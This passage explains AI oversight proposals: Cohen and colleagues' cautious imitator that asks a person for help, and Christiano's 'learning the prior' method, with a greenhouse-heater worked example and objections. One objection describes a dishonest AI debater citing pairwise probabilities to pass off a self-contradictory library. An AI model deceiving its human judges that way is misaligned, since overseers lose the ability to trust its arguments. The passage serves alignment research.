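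Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses give opening the valve 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, any agent that stays within a given limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the trusted person. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

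Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently. Several networks could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. An overseer could take a similar approach to verdicts by having several models score each policy and using the lowest score. But she would then reject more good policies, and models trained on much the same text would still miss some of the same problems.

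### Learning the prior

Christiano's own remedy is to give the system a better prior from the start, so that no part of it can do better by using a different one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the method, which other researchers call imitative generalisation.

Suppose D is a large set of past questions x with known answers y, and the overseer wants answers to new questions of a different kind. Ordinarily she would train a network on D and hope that it generalises well. Under Christiano's method, she instead looks for a text Z that states background assumptions, such as forecasting rules and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z). They also say what they would predict for particular questions if Z were true, and a network f learns to imitate those predictions. The system then searches for the Z that maximises

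log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

summing over the questions in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the reasoning from assumptions to predictions. Because f trains on a random sample that includes the new questions, it only has to fill in the gaps between human judgements.

Suppose D contains records of greenhouses whose heaters people controlled, and the overseer wants to know whether an AI could control one. The two candidates are:

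- **Z₁:** Cold kills crops, so a heater protects them whoever controls it.
- **Z₂:** Growers' skill protects crops, so a heater works only when a grower controls it.

People give Z₁ a prior of 1/4 and Z₂ a prior of 1/4,096. By chance, Z₂ fits the records slightly better. The table gives the scores in bits, assuming Z₂ keeps the same advantage per night if the overseer collects more records.

| | Log prior | Fit, 50 nights | Total | Fit, 200 nights | Total |
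|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | −2 | −30 | −32 | −120 | −122 |
| Z₂ | −12 | −26 | −38 | −104 | −116 |

With 50 nights of records, Z₁ wins because people find it much more plausible, and the overseer concludes that the AI's heater would work. A network trained only on the records might have learned either rule, depending on which was easier to learn. With 200 nights, Z₂ wins because the evidence is strong enough to outweigh people's first impressions.

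The method would move a model towards an endorsed prior, because the weights on rival assumptions would come from human judgement rather than from what a network learns easily. The overseer could also read Z and object to it. An updateless overseer would need to choose D's contents carefully, since the method updates on them. If D includes reports of how Omega's coin landed, the best Z will state the result. Christiano wants Z to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for a quantity, but that helps only with facts that D doesn't settle.

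### Objections to learning the prior

Searching for a good text is likely to be harder than training a network on D directly, and f has to learn what follows from each new candidate while the search is running. Developers who skipped both steps would get useful predictions sooner. Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve such problems, unless they turn out to be impossible. Beth Barnes, who has also worked on the idea, said in a 2021 interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right.

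If Z is a few pages long, the predictions can be no better than those of a person who has read it. Christiano therefore suggests that Z could be as large as a library, with AI systems debating which passages bear on each question. A person can then use Z without reading it all, but still has to judge how plausible the whole of it is. If a library contains 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false.

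People can't settle this by checking a few statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows why with a four-sided die. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are each 50% likely. Any two of them have a 25% chance of both being true, and so do all three together. If the last statement is changed to "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three can't all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the pairs as evidence for a library that contradicts itself.

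**Z may turn into a network.** Christiano later concluded that a competitive Z would have to resemble the structure of the ordinary network it was meant to replace. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the idea, thought Z would probably end up being the network's weights. People would then have to understand a network's internals to judge Z, which is the problem interpretability researchers already face.

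**The network's own prior may still influence the answers.** The predictor f is a neural network, and Shah has pointed out that rewarding it for generalising as people do doesn't guarantee that it will. Random checks of its answers could also miss rare disasters, as samples of stories can.

The network's prior could also return through Prior(Z). Reading thousands of candidate texts takes a long time, so an overseer may have a language model estimate how plausible each one is. The weights would then come from the model's training text again. To prevent that, she would have to judge for herself at least the assumptions that decide the verdict, such as whether a heater works regardless of who controls it.
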